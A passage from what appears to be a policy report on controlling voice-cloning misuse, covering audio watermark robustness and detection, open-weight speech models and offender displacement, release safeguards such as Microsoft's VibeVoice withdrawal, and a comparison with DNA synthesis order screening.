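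The results look less secure when audio passes through a codec repeatedly. Lee and colleagues report that a few passes through a different neural codec removed CRAW's mark. After eight passes through the same codec, their detector still found Redwing in 80.7% of a dialogue model's answers, compared with 8.3% for an older method that also works during generation. On two text-to-speech models, each tested with its own codec, the rates were 84.7% and 99.8%. Eight passes are harsher treatment than most audio will get, so this is a useful stress test but a poor guide to ordinary use. Redwing also has to fit the vendor's model and codec, whereas CRAW works with any finished audio.

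Detecting a watermark is easier than reading an account number from it. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions*, tested 16-bit messages in 600 recordings. After processing by six programs that rebuild speech, AudioSeal got 53% of the bits right on average, barely better than guessing, while the paper's new method got 97%. But 11% of the time, the message the new method read was closest to another recording's message. After noise removal, it got 92% of the bits right and matched the wrong message 27% of the time. The test set contained few messages to confuse with one another, so a vendor with a million accounts should expect more mistakes unless it uses a longer code.

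Other researchers put the mark into broader features of the sound. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *LambdaMark* that their detector was right 99.92% of the time after common distortions and recovered 97.94% of the bits. Their mark also remained detectable in the output of a model trained further on marked recordings. A narrator could therefore mark their own audiobooks and later show that someone had used them to train an unauthorised clone. The result doesn't show whether the mark would survive in an instant clone, which involves no further training and is the kind a scammer is most likely to use.

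A mark can even be in the words. *SSTMark*, by Chu, Chen and Lu (2026), transcribes generated speech, replaces some words with synonyms and generates the speech again. A secret key gives each word a 0 or a 1 depending on the word before it, and the software prefers synonyms with a 1. The detector transcribes a suspect recording, finds the share *p* of ones among its *N* words, and computes

*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *N*)

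A 75-word script, about 30 seconds of speech, should contain 37 or 38 ones by chance. Limiting false alarms to 1% requires a detection threshold of about 48 ones, and limiting them to one in a million requires about 58. At the 1% rate, Chu and colleagues report average detection 16.9% higher than the best competing method after compression and 4.6% higher after other edits.

The method suits telephone recordings because it needs only a good transcript. But an author who pays for an audiobook will not accept changes to the wording, and neither will a patient who has typed exactly what they want to say. The method would suit a chatbot that composes its own answers much better than a service that reads out a customer's script.

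### Telephone calls and loudspeakers

Most older marks survive the lower sampling rate of a traditional phone call, as the table shows. The other processing in a call is a bigger threat. A phone may remove background noise and cancel echoes, the network compresses the speech, and bad reception causes gaps. Together, these steps may destroy a mark that would survive each one alone. The strong MP3 compression in Chernin and Fetaya's test only roughly approximates phone compression, because telephone codecs work differently.

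Playing a clone through a loudspeaker further damages the watermark. A scammer may play the clone aloud next to a phone, or a victim may put the call on speaker and record it with another device. The mark then has to survive the loudspeaker, the microphone and the echo of the room, and it can become unreadable even when the sound remains clear to a listener. Wen and colleagues tested replay at several distances, and Serra and colleagues conclude from their results that all available methods were vulnerable to it.

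However, the replay test used only five samples for each method. If a mark failed in all five, its true survival rate could still be as high as 45%. Replay is clearly a problem, but the test is too small to show how many of a police force's recordings would still contain a readable mark. It also predates the sturdier methods of 2026.

### Warnings, labels and investigations

Warning people during a call would require a detector on the recipient's phone or in the telephone network. It would have to recognise the marks of many vendors within seconds and hardly ever be wrong. For a phone company carrying 100 million calls a day, a false alarm rate of 0.001% would mean 1,000 mistaken warnings a day, and a rate of 1% would mean a million. People would soon ignore warnings that were usually wrong.

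A correct detection could also mislead people. A patient who calls the bank with a clone of their own voice is using synthetic speech honestly, and so is a clinic with an automated appointment line. A mark that shows only that speech is synthetic cannot distinguish these callers from a scammer. An unmarked call could still be a scam, made in a human voice or with a system that doesn't add marks, so a phone should never present an unmarked call as safe.

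Researchers disagree about whether existing marks work in real time. San Roman and colleagues say that AudioSeal's detector is fast enough for live streams, while *CallShield* (2026), which describes a way to authenticate callers, lists AudioSeal as unsuitable for real-time use. Real-time speed matters less for detecting a vendor's mark, because the vendor has already added it and the listener's phone can wait a second or two. To mark a genuine caller's speech, a phone must add the mark while the person is talking, which CallShield does in 40-millisecond pieces.

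*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also marks the genuine caller. The caller's phone emits sound too high to hear and picks up its reflections from the moving mouth and jaw. Software combines these movements with the speech to make a mark, and the recipient's phone checks that the two match. The system adds less than 200 milliseconds of delay, and its developers tested it with 22 speakers and eight models of phone. It protects people from clones made with any tool, but both the caller and the recipient need the app, and very strong compression weakens detection. A patient who speaks through a device would fail the check because their mouth isn't producing the words.

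Platforms have an easier task because they can examine a file before publishing it. They can read C2PA metadata at upload, before their own compression breaks the signature, and search for a watermark if the metadata is missing. A simple "synthetic" mark is enough for a label, including those some laws require. Platforms would run the detector themselves, since sending a billion clips a day to dozens of vendors would be slow and would reveal users' uploads to all of them.

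Investigators have more time and far fewer recordings. They can ask a vendor to run its most sensitive detector, apply its classifier and search its stored fingerprints. If a watermark and a stored record agree, they are much stronger evidence together than either is alone, because a mistaken detection is unlikely to point to an account that really generated a matching clip. The vendor can run all of these checks in private, but investigators first have to know which vendor to ask.

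### Secret or shared detectors

A vendor that publishes its watermark detector lets anyone check a recording, but also helps attackers defeat the mark. San Roman and colleagues found that attackers with full access to AudioSeal's detector could raise its error rate by about 80% while keeping the audio quality high. Attackers without that access had to degrade the sound badly to raise it by 50%. The researchers advise vendors to publish their training code and disclose that they mark their audio, but to keep the detector's parameters secret.

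If every vendor follows this advice, someone with a suspicious clip may have to submit it to each vendor in turn, and each check adds another chance of a false match. If 20 vendors each ran a detector with a 1% false alarm rate, about 18% of unmarked clips would be falsely matched to at least one vendor. With a false alarm rate of one in 65,536, the figure would be about 0.03%.

A general detector that recognised any watermark would avoid this search, but current ones are weak. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 126,500 hours of clean, marked and distorted audio in 25 languages, using ten watermarking methods. They trained a detector on six methods and tested it on three others. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 88.3 on the familiar methods and about 63 on the unfamiliar ones. At its normal threshold, it found only 9% of the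 clips with unfamiliar marks in one test and 31% in the other. These tests also introduced new languages or accents, so unfamiliar marks may not explain the whole drop. Noise, compression or a change of speed brought the detector close to guessing. A detector built for one mark does far better, so vendors have to share something if others are to read their marks.

Vendors could share their detectors without making them public by giving them to a single trusted body. That body would check clips for platforms, phone companies and police, and refuse users who submitted hundreds of slightly different versions of one clip. Serra and colleagues also mention asymmetric watermarks, for which the vendor publishes the detector but keeps the embedder private. This makes forgery harder, but attackers can still test their clips against the published detector.

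Two marks could meet most of these needs. A standard mark that anyone can read would identify the speech as synthetic and name the vendor. A secret mark would help the vendor find the account, and might remain if someone removed the public one. Each mark can affect the sound and interfere with the other, so vendors would have to test them together.

Watermark forgery has had less attention than removal. A politician recorded saying something damaging could have someone add a vendor's watermark to the genuine recording and then call it a fake. Sedaghati and colleagues point out that forged watermarks could also frame innocent users. A vendor that keeps fingerprints of the audio it generates could expose the forgery because it would find no record of the clip, but one that relied on the watermark alone might wrongly confirm that its service made the recording.

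### Who marks audio now

Vendors publish little about their watermarks. ElevenLabs lists C2PA and its public classifier among its safeguards, but no watermark. OpenAI watermarked the output of its Voice Engine preview but did not offer a public watermark detector.

Resemble AI developed Perth, one of the ten watermarking methods in the VoxWatermark collection. Outside researchers could apply Perth to recordings of their choice, so a Perth mark alone would not prove that a clip came from Resemble's service. Serra and colleagues note that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Sony have also produced watermarking research, but publishing a method doesn't mean that a company uses it in its commercial voices.

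Senator Hassan's questions about watermarks appear to have no public answers yet. No vendor appears to have published how often its watermark can still be detected after a phone call, or how often its detector wrongly attributes other audio to its service. A police officer with a recording can currently try one public classifier, but there is no central place to ask about other services.

### Evidence from real calls

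Vendors could find out fairly cheaply whether their watermarks survive telephone calls. They could generate several thousand clips, play them over different networks and phones, and record them as victims do, from voicemail or with a second device held near a loudspeaker. They should report detection rates for clips of 3, 10 and 30 seconds, because a scam may contain very little cloned speech. To show that false alarms are rarer than 10 in a million, they would need to test about 300,000 unmarked recordings without a false match.

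A harder but more valuable study would use recordings of real scams. Banks and police could collect suspected voice clones and send them to every large vendor, or to a shared detector. If vendors marked all their output and found their marks in 60 of 200 recordings, at least 30% of the sample would have come from hosted services. If the call tests had shown that only half of all marks survive, the best estimate would be about 60%. This would be direct evidence of the share of cloned-voice fraud that passes through vendors, which both sides of the argument about displacement now guess. The sample would contain too many robocalls and voicemails, because few people record an unexpected call from someone posing as a relative in trouble.

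Investigators could then try to trace the 60 marked recordings to accounts and then to people. If most of the recordings led to accounts paid for with stolen cards, better watermarks would help little without better customer vetting. If even 20 led to someone the police could question, tracing would have worked far more often than the public record of voice cloning cases suggests.

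## Do open-weight speech models make vendor controls ineffective?

A scammer who runs an open-weight model at home avoids every control a vendor can apply. Sceptics conclude that these controls mostly burden honest customers. This is true only if open-weight models clone voices well enough for fraud, offenders use them, and people blocked by a vendor switch to them instead of giving up. Researchers have measured the quality of these models in detail, but they know much less about which tools offenders use and almost nothing about what offenders do after a vendor blocks them.

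### How well open-weight models clone a voice

Developers often compare cloning systems on a test set called Seed-TTS. Each system receives a few seconds of someone's speech and reads new sentences in that voice. Speech recognition software counts the words that came out wrong, and speaker verification software scores how similar the voice is to the original, here out of 100. The English results below are a selection from *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

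| Model | Availability | Word errors | Speaker similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed-TTS | Closed | 2.25% | 76.2 |
| MiniMax-Speech | Hosted | 1.65% | 69.2 |
| VoxCPM2 | Open-weight | 1.84% | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-TTS | Open-weight | 1.23% | 71.7 |
| MOSS-TTS | Open-weight | 1.92% | 69.3 |
| F5-TTS | Open-weight | 2.00% | 67.0 |

VoxCPM2 scored within a point of Seed-TTS on voice likeness and well above MiniMax-Speech, while Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS made the fewest word errors of any system in the comparison. But Seed-TTS is a ByteDance model from 2024, and the comparison leaves out ElevenLabs. These tests often use older models as competitors. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), for example, compares open and hosted systems across 11 languages but uses an ElevenLabs model from 2023.

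Small differences in similarity scores may also mean little to a listener. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 people judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. They answered "different" 41% of the time when one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker. The study also compared listeners' judgments with the scores of eleven speech models. A model that was wrong about the speaker 12% of the time matched listeners as well as models that were wrong less than 2% of the time.

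Listening tests show clearer differences between the open models. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), three listeners heard a real recording from a meeting and a clone saying the same words, then chose which was real. They would have chosen a perfect clone half the time. They chose Qwen3-TTS's clone in 27% of rounds when the model had worked from a recording and its transcript, and in 36% when it had worked from a speaker embedding alone. They chose clones from Chatterbox, an open model from the vendor Resemble AI, in 9% of rounds, those from XTTS-v2 in 6% and those from F5-TTS in 1%. The listeners said that the clones lacked background sounds and breathing, and kept too steady a pace. The test had very few listeners, and it also made clones easier to detect than they would be in a scam call, because someone who answers the phone has no genuine recording to compare.

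The best hosted services still sound more natural. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* asks users which of two clips sounds better and turns their votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected share of votes for the one rated *R*₁ is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

In August 2026, the best open-weight model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, ranked 20th with a rating of 1,123. Speechify's Simba 3.2 ranked first with 1,229, so listeners would prefer it to Fish Audio S2 Pro about 65% of the time. By November, ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 led with 1,341, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. If the ratings are comparable between the two months, listeners would prefer Eleven v4 to Fish Audio S2 Pro about 78% of the time.

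Those votes were on ready-made voices and don't reliably predict how well a model clones. Qwen3-TTS and XTTS-v2 had almost the same rating in August (915 and 914), yet Qwen3-TTS's clones fooled listeners in Baroudi and colleagues' test several times as often. Hosted services can also rank differently on quality and on likeness to the original speaker. Listeners in *HeyGen Voice* (2026) preferred Eleven v4 to Cartesia on every measure of quality, but gave Cartesia 62% of their votes on likeness. A scammer posing as a relative would probably care more about likeness than sound quality.

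How well people can detect fake speech may depend more on how a model generates it than on whether the model's weights are public. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a large study of how well people spot fake audio, found that listeners correctly judged audio from commercial systems and from autoregressive models, which generate speech piece by piece, 61% to 66% of the time. They were right 75% to 77% of the time about audio from older designs and flow-matching models such as F5-TTS. Several recent open models, including Qwen3-TTS, are autoregressive.

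Open models also cover many languages and need little audio. VoxCPM2 supports 30 languages, and *X-Voice* (2026) describes a system that can reproduce a person's voice in 30 languages, including ones the person doesn't speak. Saygili and colleagues, who built Alania-2 on VoxCPM2's design, found that 20 to 30 seconds of reference audio worked best. The extra training for a professional clone took about two minutes, so vendors are no longer the only ones who can make such clones. Alania-2 produced its first sound in 32 milliseconds, fast enough for conversation.

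A gaming computer can run an open-weight speech model such as Qwen3-TTS. The model has 1.7 billion parameters, and each parameter usually takes two bytes of memory, so it needs about 3.4 gigabytes plus some working space. The remaining gap in quality between open and hosted models probably makes little difference in a 30-second phone call, though an audiobook publisher would notice it.

### How much skill the tools require

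Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, recorded himself reading a page of his website and had Qwen3-TTS read a different text in his voice. The interface had a box for the text and a button labelled "Clone & Generate". Willison concluded that voice cloning was now "available to anyone with a GPU", the graphics chip that runs most AI models. Users may not even need their own GPU, because anyone can run an open model on a server and let strangers use it through a web page. The owner of such a hosted service may apply no checks and may be hard to find.

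Live impersonation takes more work. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, by Alobera, López and Lasa (September 2025), describes how their team at the security company NCC Group did it. They adapted an existing model to a target's voice in a few hours, using minutes of speech from public sources. A colleague could then speak in that voice on the phone. A laptop with a modest graphics chip was enough for a working demonstration. NCC Group has since used the method in security tests for clients, and the clients' staff reset passwords, changed email addresses and gave away confidential information.

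The company did not report how many calls failed, or how often the same callers would have succeeded in their own voices. Its staff also disguised their caller ID, and a specialist in telephone deception studied the target's way of speaking and the client's internal procedures. People with those skills were fooling employees long before voice cloning. The study is good evidence that a small professional team can run live impersonation without a vendor, but not that someone ElevenLabs has just turned away could do so the same day.

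Open models also go wrong in ways that a beginner may not understand. In Baroudi and colleagues' tests, changing one word in the transcript of a very short reference recording often made Qwen3-TTS repeat, skip or add words. With three-word transcripts, this happened about 65% of the time. XTTS-v2 produced suspect output for 18.5% of all clips, mostly when working from short utterances. A scammer who prepares a recording in advance can try again, but an error could end a live call.

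### Which tools offenders use

The tool used is publicly known in only a few cases of voice-cloning misuse. Users of 4chan cloned celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs in 2023, and Pindrop traced the Biden robocall to the same company in 2024. Later that year, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported that a Russian influence campaign had very likely used ElevenLabs for voice-overs in several languages, based partly on a match from ElevenLabs' own classifier. Those voice-overs were not necessarily clones of particular people's voices.

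Most accounts of fraud leave the question open, and neither of the two described here names any software. The letters published by the Joint Economic Committee mention dozens of suspicious calls reported to police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, in 2024. The callers deceived at least two people, one of whom paid $5,000. Which?'s *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* reports that National Trading Standards in Britain warned of callers who pretend to conduct a "lifestyle survey" and use cloned voices to set up direct debits without permission.

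The named cases fit Brookman's claim that offenders mostly use commercial tools, but they would probably look much the same if he were wrong, because commercial tools are easier to identify. ElevenLabs has a public classifier, and detection companies have studied the audio its service produces closely. A home user can modify an open model, and no company holds an account record that could confirm a match. If 200 frauds were split evenly between hosted and open tools, and investigators could identify the tool in 40% of the hosted cases but only 5% of the open ones, they would identify 40 hosted cases and 5 open ones. Hosted tools would then account for 89% of the identified cases, although offenders used them in only half of the frauds.

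The choice of cases adds to this bias, because investigators put far more effort into impersonations of a president than into scam calls imitating someone's grandson. The best-known cases also predate the current open models, so even an accurate count from 2024 would not describe the situation in 2026.

Live impersonation may still have been rare in 2025. *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work* quotes the security company Group-IB as saying that open projects and commercial services had demonstrated it, but that its use in real attacks "remains limited." Group-IB expected faster processing to make it more common.

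### What blocked offenders do next

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly outside computing. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to crime that the measure did not directly target. In 26% of them, some crime had moved to another place, time, target or method. In 27%, the untargeted crime had also fallen, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In studies that allowed an overall calculation, less crime usually moved to other places than was prevented.

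The 26% is how often researchers saw any displacement, however small, not the share of blocked offenders who carry on. The review is still evidence against the assumption that blocking one opportunity never reduces crime.

Many of the obstacles to displacement in a city are absent online. A burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar street and learn who lives there, whereas a scammer can download another model in minutes. One person who solves an installation problem can publish the solution for everyone. Other obstacles remain, such as limited skill, habit and doubt about whether the next tool will work. Offenders might also assume that every vendor now checks consent and not try a laxer one.

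A consent rule that covers only some vendors resembles Britain's policy on steering locks. New cars in Britain had the locks from 1971, and thieves turned to older cars without them. West Germany had required locks on every car in the early 1960s, including those already on the road, and theft fell overall. Britain's older cars were eventually scrapped, but people can copy a downloaded model indefinitely.

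Booter services are a closer comparison. Customers pay a few tens of dollars a month to flood a website or a rival gamer with traffic until the connection fails. Like cheap voice cloning services, booters serve people who could not easily build the tool themselves. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of police interventions. Closing a single service reduced attacks only briefly, but a coordinated FBI operation against several services in December 2018 cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Many customers evidently did not find a substitute at once, though the market recovered. However, these closures and arrests probably frighten customers more than a failed consent check does.

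When a site bans AI models, users may move them elsewhere. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-generator sharing site Civitai banned models built to depict real people. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. This doesn't show how many of Civitai's casual visitors went looking for them.

A scammer blocked by a vendor can also switch to a method that doesn't need a cloned voice, instead of finding another cloning tool. Family-emergency scams worked before voice cloning, and sending a text message costs even less than cloning a voice. The vendor's controls still reduce harm if the new method fools fewer people.

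### From blocked clones to prevented misuse

The earlier formula for displacement counted all hosted vendors together. Some of them will not apply strict controls, so it is more realistic to count only those that do:

share of misuse prevented = *s* × *b* × (1 − *d*)

*s* is the share of voice-clone misuse that goes through vendors with the controls, *b* is the share of that misuse the controls block, and *d* is the share of blocked users who succeed with another tool, including one from a laxer vendor. In the table, *b* is 0.8. All the inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

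| | Half of blocked users succeed elsewhere (*d* = 0.5) | Nine in ten succeed elsewhere (*d* = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled vendors carry 70% of misuse (*s* = 0.7) | 28% | 5.6% |
| Controlled vendors carry 30% of misuse (*s* = 0.3) | 12% | 2.4% |

The same consent check could therefore prevent more than a quarter of all misuse or almost none. Over these ranges, *d* matters more than *s*. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 removes four-fifths of the benefit, while lowering *s* from 0.7 to 0.3 removes a little over half.

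The value for *b* is a generous assumption, because nobody has published how often a strict consent check stops a current clone. If *b* were 0.4, every figure in the table would halve.

The three quantities also affect one another. Simple checks mainly stop careless offenders, who are the least likely to install a model at home, so *d* is probably lower among blocked users than among offenders in general. Stricter checks raise *b* by stopping offenders who are more capable and more likely to find another tool, so doubling the share blocked would prevent less than twice as much misuse. Open models may also reduce *b*, because an offender can use one to fake a consent reading at a vendor with better voices.

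### The case for stopping casual offenders

Advocates of vendor controls can still support them while accepting that skilled criminals will switch to open-weight models. Much misuse of voice cloning doesn't require a criminal organisation. A pupil might want to humiliate a teacher, or a man might want to send threats in his ex-partner's voice. The athletic director who faked a recording of his principal had a grudge against one person. People like these often act on impulse, and may give up if a vendor refuses them and the alternative is an evening of installing software.

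The argument is convincing for harassment but weaker for fraud. Suppose a vendor blocks 80 casual offenders and 20 skilled ones, and 30% of the casual offenders and 95% of the skilled ones succeed with another tool. Then 43 of the 100 carry on, so the controls have stopped 57% of the offenders. But if each casual offender steals $1,000 and each skilled one steals $10,000, those 43 still steal $214,000 of the $280,000 that all 100 would have stolen, so the controls prevent only 24% of the losses.

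Which percentage matters more depends on the harm. Dollars are a poor measure for comparing an engineering firm's losses with a retired couple's, and a fake recording that ends someone's career may involve no money. Vendors and regulators should therefore estimate *d* separately for harassment, family-emergency scams and corporate fraud.

Blocking an offender who then switches to an open-weight model deprives the police of evidence. A customer of a hosted service leaves payment details, scripts and perhaps a watermark, while someone running a model at home leaves nothing with a vendor. For offenders who are very likely to switch, a vendor might achieve more by quietly flagging the account and alerting the police than by refusing the first request. This makes most sense for repeat offenders whom the police are already investigating, because few police forces could respond before a family-emergency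 scam was over.

The skill needed to switch to an open model is also falling as installers get simpler and more websites offer open models without safeguards, so a low *d* in 2026 might not stay low for long.

### Safeguards on the models themselves

Developers who release open-weight models can try to make that switch harder. The easiest step is to forbid impersonation in the licence. A company with a reputation and assets may comply, and the developer could sue one that did not. A scammer who is already committing fraud has little reason to worry about breaching a licence.

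Hugging Face lets developers gate a model by requiring users to log in, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download it. This gives the developer some of a vendor's ability to vet people, but only before the download. Any approved user can then post a copy elsewhere, and the developer can't see what people generate with the model.

Withholding the part of a model that clones voices is more effective. When the French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026, it left out the encoder, which turns a reference recording into data the rest of the model can use. Anyone who tries to clone a voice with the public files gets an error message, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* lists 20 preset voices that users can choose from. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that they have to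 go through Mistral's own platform to use a different voice. Mistral can apply the same controls there as any vendor.

Withholding the encoder seems to have kept a capable cloning tool from the public. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that listeners in Mistral's own test preferred the full model's clones to those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons, although Flash v2.5 dates from 2024. Mistral also had a commercial reason to withhold the encoder. It replaced the permissive licence of its earlier Voxtral models with a non-commercial one, so businesses have to pay for the hosted version. Withholding the encoder prevents cloning only until someone trains a replacement, and it does nothing to restrict VoxCPM2 or Qwen3-TTS.

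Built-in watermarks are a weak safeguard on open models. Resemble AI's Chatterbox adds the company's Perth watermark to its output, but a user can delete that step. A watermark that developers train into the model's parameters would be harder to remove, although further training might weaken it. Watermarks still help with honest users and with offenders who don't know about them.

General detectors can't yet make up for missing watermarks. Baroudi and colleagues tested AASIST, an anti-spoofing model trained on 2019 data, without adapting it. It caught 86% to 91% of XTTS-v2's clones in ordinary speech. In meeting speech, it caught 1% of Qwen3-TTS's embedding-based clones and wrongly flagged 17% of the real recordings. A detector trained on newer data would probably do better.

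Sites that host open-weight models can also limit misuse. Many run demonstrations in which a visitor uploads a recording and receives a clone without installing anything. Like a vendor, the site could require a consent reading, keep logs and refuse known scam scripts. It could also remove models trained to imitate a named person after a complaint, which would affect legitimate research much less than banning general cloning models. People could still run models at home, but these rules would remove the easiest alternative to a commercial service and the one casual offenders are most likely to find.

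### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice shows how little a developer can do after release. Microsoft published the system on 25 August 2025. It could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and users could clone each voice from a short recording. At the time, Microsoft limited custom voices on its paid service to approved customers.

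Eleven days later, Microsoft announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech-generation code. It did not describe the misuse or say how much it had found. In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in a copy of the page (Microsoft, 2025), the company said it had disabled the project until it was "confident", which suggests it first considered a temporary closure.

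A user had posted a community backup of VibeVoice, including the original code, the day before the notice. The larger version of the model is still available from Hugging Face, where the VibeVoice page includes instructions for cloning a voice from a reference recording. A version rewritten for Hugging Face's standard software library is easier to use than the original release. Microsoft's own page continued to link to the smaller version's parameters after Microsoft removed the code that ran them.

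The Hugging Face page forbids using the model for live deepfakes, or to impersonate someone without "explicit, recorded consent". It says the developers embedded a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark in the output, and log requests to detect abuse. These measures could plausibly work on a service that the developers run, but someone who runs the model on a private computer can edit the software and doesn't need to send the developers any requests. The page also refers to the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so it is unclear whether the ban on impersonation binds anyone.

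Microsoft changed its approach for its next release, a smaller real-time model published in December 2025 that starts speaking after about 300 milliseconds. It supplied the model's voices only as ready-made embedded data, "to mitigate deepfake risks", and told users who wanted other voices to contact the team. This is close to Mistral's method and much more sensible than releasing everything and withdrawing it later.

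The withdrawal may have deterred some people who found a dead link and stopped looking, but it is hard to say whether it prevented any harm. Anyone who persisted could find a copy, and within a year better models were available. In August 2026, both versions of VibeVoice had naturalness ratings below 970, more than 150 points behind the best open-weight model. Removing one model has little effect when comparable ones are easy to find, so developers have the most influence over misuse before they publish.

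### Data that would settle *s* and *d*

Police already have some of the evidence needed to estimate *s*. When they arrest people for voice fraud, they often seize phones and computers, which may contain cloning software, account emails or payment receipts. If forces recorded the tool used in every such case, 100 cases would give the hosted share to within about ten percentage points. This sample would avoid the main bias in the public cases, their reliance on someone recognising a model from its sound. It would still cover only offenders who were caught, and these may be less skilled than the rest. A study of watermarks in recordings of real scams would have different biases, so agreement between the two would make the estimate more credible.

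Vendors could help researchers separate *s* from *b*. If all large vendors used the same format to answer Senator Hassan's questions about cloning without consent, researchers could compare the reported counts with the number of frauds later traced to each company. The vendors would also have to say which of their services required a consent check, because *s* covers only misuse that passes through the controls.

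Measuring *d* requires tracking people after a vendor blocks them. Vendors could compare scrambled card numbers and device identifiers to learn how many blocked customers turn up at another vendor within a month. Privacy law might limit such sharing, and the comparison would miss everyone who moved to an open model. Interviews with convicted offenders could provide some of the missing information, although offenders may exaggerate their skill or hide tools they hope to use again.

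A vendor could also introduce a stricter check in some countries a few months before others, and researchers could compare reports of cloned-voice fraud in the two groups. They would need much better fraud statistics than now exist. They might detect a fall of 28%, but they couldn't distinguish a fall of 2.4% from ordinary monthly changes.

The cheapest useful experiment would recruit 200 people with ordinary computer skills rather than offenders. Researchers would ask them to clone a consenting volunteer's voice with a hosted service that always refuses, then offer a cash prize to anyone who produced a convincing clone by other means within three hours. The share who succeeded would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The experiment would measure ability and persistence for a modest reward, without a criminal motive or fear of arrest, so it would be only a rough guide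 to *d* among casual offenders. Repeating it every six months would show how quickly people with ordinary computer skills were gaining access to tools outside any vendor's control.

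## How voice cloning controls compare with DNA synthesis order screening

Companies that make DNA to order have spent twenty years on a problem much like the one voice cloning vendors face. A customer uploads a sequence, which is the order of the chemical units (nucleotides) in a piece of DNA, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Nearly all customers are doing research or developing products such as vaccines, but a few might want to build a dangerous virus. Suppliers try to catch them through order screening, which means checking both the sequence and the customer before making the DNA.

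Much of this practice would also suit voice cloning. But order screening is affordable largely because some DNA sequences are hazardous no matter who orders them, and that isn't true of any voice.

### How a supplier screens an order

Screening starts with the sequence. Software divides the order into short stretches, for instance of 50 nucleotides, and compares each with databases of known genes. If the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order as containing a "sequence of concern". An exact match is almost never a coincidence. DNA has four letters, so the chance that two random 50-letter stretches are identical is

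1 / 4⁵⁰ ≈ 1 / 10³⁰

DNA synthesis screening produces false alarms because dangerous microbes share many routine genes with harmless relatives, so an order can match a dangerous microbe's DNA and still pose no danger.

The supplier also checks the customer. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four sets of rules from 2024 and found that all use two tiers. Every new customer gives a name, an institution and contact details, which the supplier checks against sources such as sanctions lists and the institution's email domain. Only customers who order a sequence of concern go through the second tier, where they must show that they do relevant research and explain what the DNA is for.

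The supplier then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. It reports suspicious orders to the authorities and keeps a record.

Two of the three authors work for IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that publishes free forms for both tiers. The form for sequences of concern includes a request for a signature from a biosafety officer at the customer's institution. If there is no such officer, the supplier looks for at least two other signs that the institution is genuine, such as legal registration or official certification.

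Identity checks are also a weak point in DNA synthesis screening. According to Carter and colleagues, some legitimate researchers in sub-Saharan Africa use personal email addresses even when they work at well-established universities, so a rule against such addresses would exclude them. Customers asked to explain their order often write only "research purposes". Even a full explanation can be hard to judge. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several different organisms and gained new respect for professional screeners.

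### How suppliers agreed on a protocol

DNA suppliers began to coordinate after a public embarrassment. In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 letters long. He had consulted scientists to make the piece as safe as possible. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), he reported that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all.

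Seven companies formed a consortium that summer and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 suppliers split over cost. One group wanted experts to examine the matches that software found. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper method, in which software would compare orders with a preselected list and nobody would review the results. The two companies would keep the list updated. Critics called the method less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months.

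In November 2009 five companies, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol. Under an updated version (International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 2018), software compared the complete sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with international gene databases, and a human expert reviewed any order that looked dangerous. Members could supply regulated sequences only to verified government, university and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research. Version 3.0, from 2024, allows sales to resellers that agree to identify the final user.

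Expert review is still expensive, while the price of DNA has fallen. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Pálya and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that the customer is legitimate, and name cost as a major barrier to wider adoption. In their own tests, as summarised by Carter and colleagues, AI models with access to publication records and sanctions lists matched human experts' accuracy at about a tenth of the cost.

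DNA suppliers can screen sequences for free with SecureDNA, an automated system that protects the privacy of customers' orders (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*). IBBIS has its own tool, commec. Both tools, like commercial ones from Aclid and Battelle, sort flagged orders into higher and lower concern. Each uses its own categories, so the same order might get a thorough review at one supplier and a brief one at another.

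### The American rules

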